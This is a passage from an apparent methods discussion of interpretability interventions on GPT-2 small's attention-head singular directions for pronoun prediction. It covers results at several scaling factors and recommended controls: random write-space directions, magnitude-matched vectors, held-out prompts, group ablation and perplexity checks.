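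| Directions changed | Prompts | Factor | Score gap before | Score gap after | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | "he" | 1 | 2.53 | −1.10 | 83.5% |
| Masculine only | "he" | 1 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 8.9% |
| All | "she" | 1 | 2.84 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Feminine only | "she" | 1 | 2.84 | 2.05 | 2.8% |
| All | "she" | 2 | 2.84 | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| All | "she" | 5 | 2.84 | −9.87 | 100% |

The score gap is the correct pronoun's score minus the opposite pronoun's score. At a factor of 1, the intervention uses amounts that the model produces on real prompts. It reverses most "he" predictions but very few "she" predictions, so other components must also help the model choose "she".

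The paper's claim of perfect control depends on the larger factors. At a factor of 20, the gap is below −40, more than fourteen times the size of any average gap the unmodified model produces here. Adding enough of a direction that raises the score of "her" will give "her" the higher score whether or not the model uses the direction for that purpose, so the informative results are those at a factor of 1.

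Adding the change at the end of the model also limits the test to the directions' immediate effect on the scores. Changing the heads' outputs where they occur would include the effects on later layers, which might amplify the change or compensate for it.

### Controls

An intervention that has an effect needs comparisons, since almost any damage to a model changes its predictions a little.

A singular direction should be compared with random directions from the head's own 64-dimensional write space. Random directions in all 768 dimensions are too easy a comparison, because the head's output has on average only a twelfth as much squared length along them as along random directions in the write space. Other singular directions from the same head are a useful second comparison, which the blog post used for its fire direction.

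Removing a pair that writes a lot usually does more damage than removing one that writes a little. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, the analyst can subtract a vector of length $|c_{ik}|$ along a random direction in the write space, at the same positions. If this does as much damage as removing the real component, the direction doesn't matter. Zou and colleagues used a similar control for the vectors they added. With random vectors of the same length, the models located the change no better than chance, so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain the results.

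**New prompts.** GPT-2 small has 9,216 OV pairs, so anyone who tests them all will find a large effect by chance. If the true effects were all zero and the measurement errors were normally distributed, the largest measured effect would be about 3.8 standard deviations above average. To avoid this problem, researchers can choose directions on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Ahmad and colleagues did this for their masks, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test prompts for the indirect-object task.

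The new prompts should differ in more than the names they contain. Zou and colleagues used separate concepts and separate candidate tokens for training and testing. They also chose their heads using only ordered digits as position labels, then tested the same heads with letters, words and shuffled labels.

Removing components one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, as the copying heads in GPT-2 small do, so a test should also remove components as a group. The reverse test keeps only the chosen components and replaces the rest to check whether the chosen ones are enough by themselves.

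When comparing joint and separate removal, scores are a safer measure than the share of predictions that change, because a prediction flips only when the score gap crosses zero. On "he" prompts, changing only the masculine directions reduced the gap by 1.93 and reversed 8.9 per cent of predictions, while changing all the directions reduced it by 3.63 and reversed 83.5 per cent. Most of the jump in reversals comes from the threshold at zero rather than from a strong interaction between the directions.

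If removing a direction also harms the model's predictions on unrelated text, the direction isn't specific to the task. The rise in perplexity on ordinary text after the removal measures this damage. Experiments that insert new values instead of removing old ones also risk the subspace illusion. Keeping inserted values within the range that occurs on real prompts reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.
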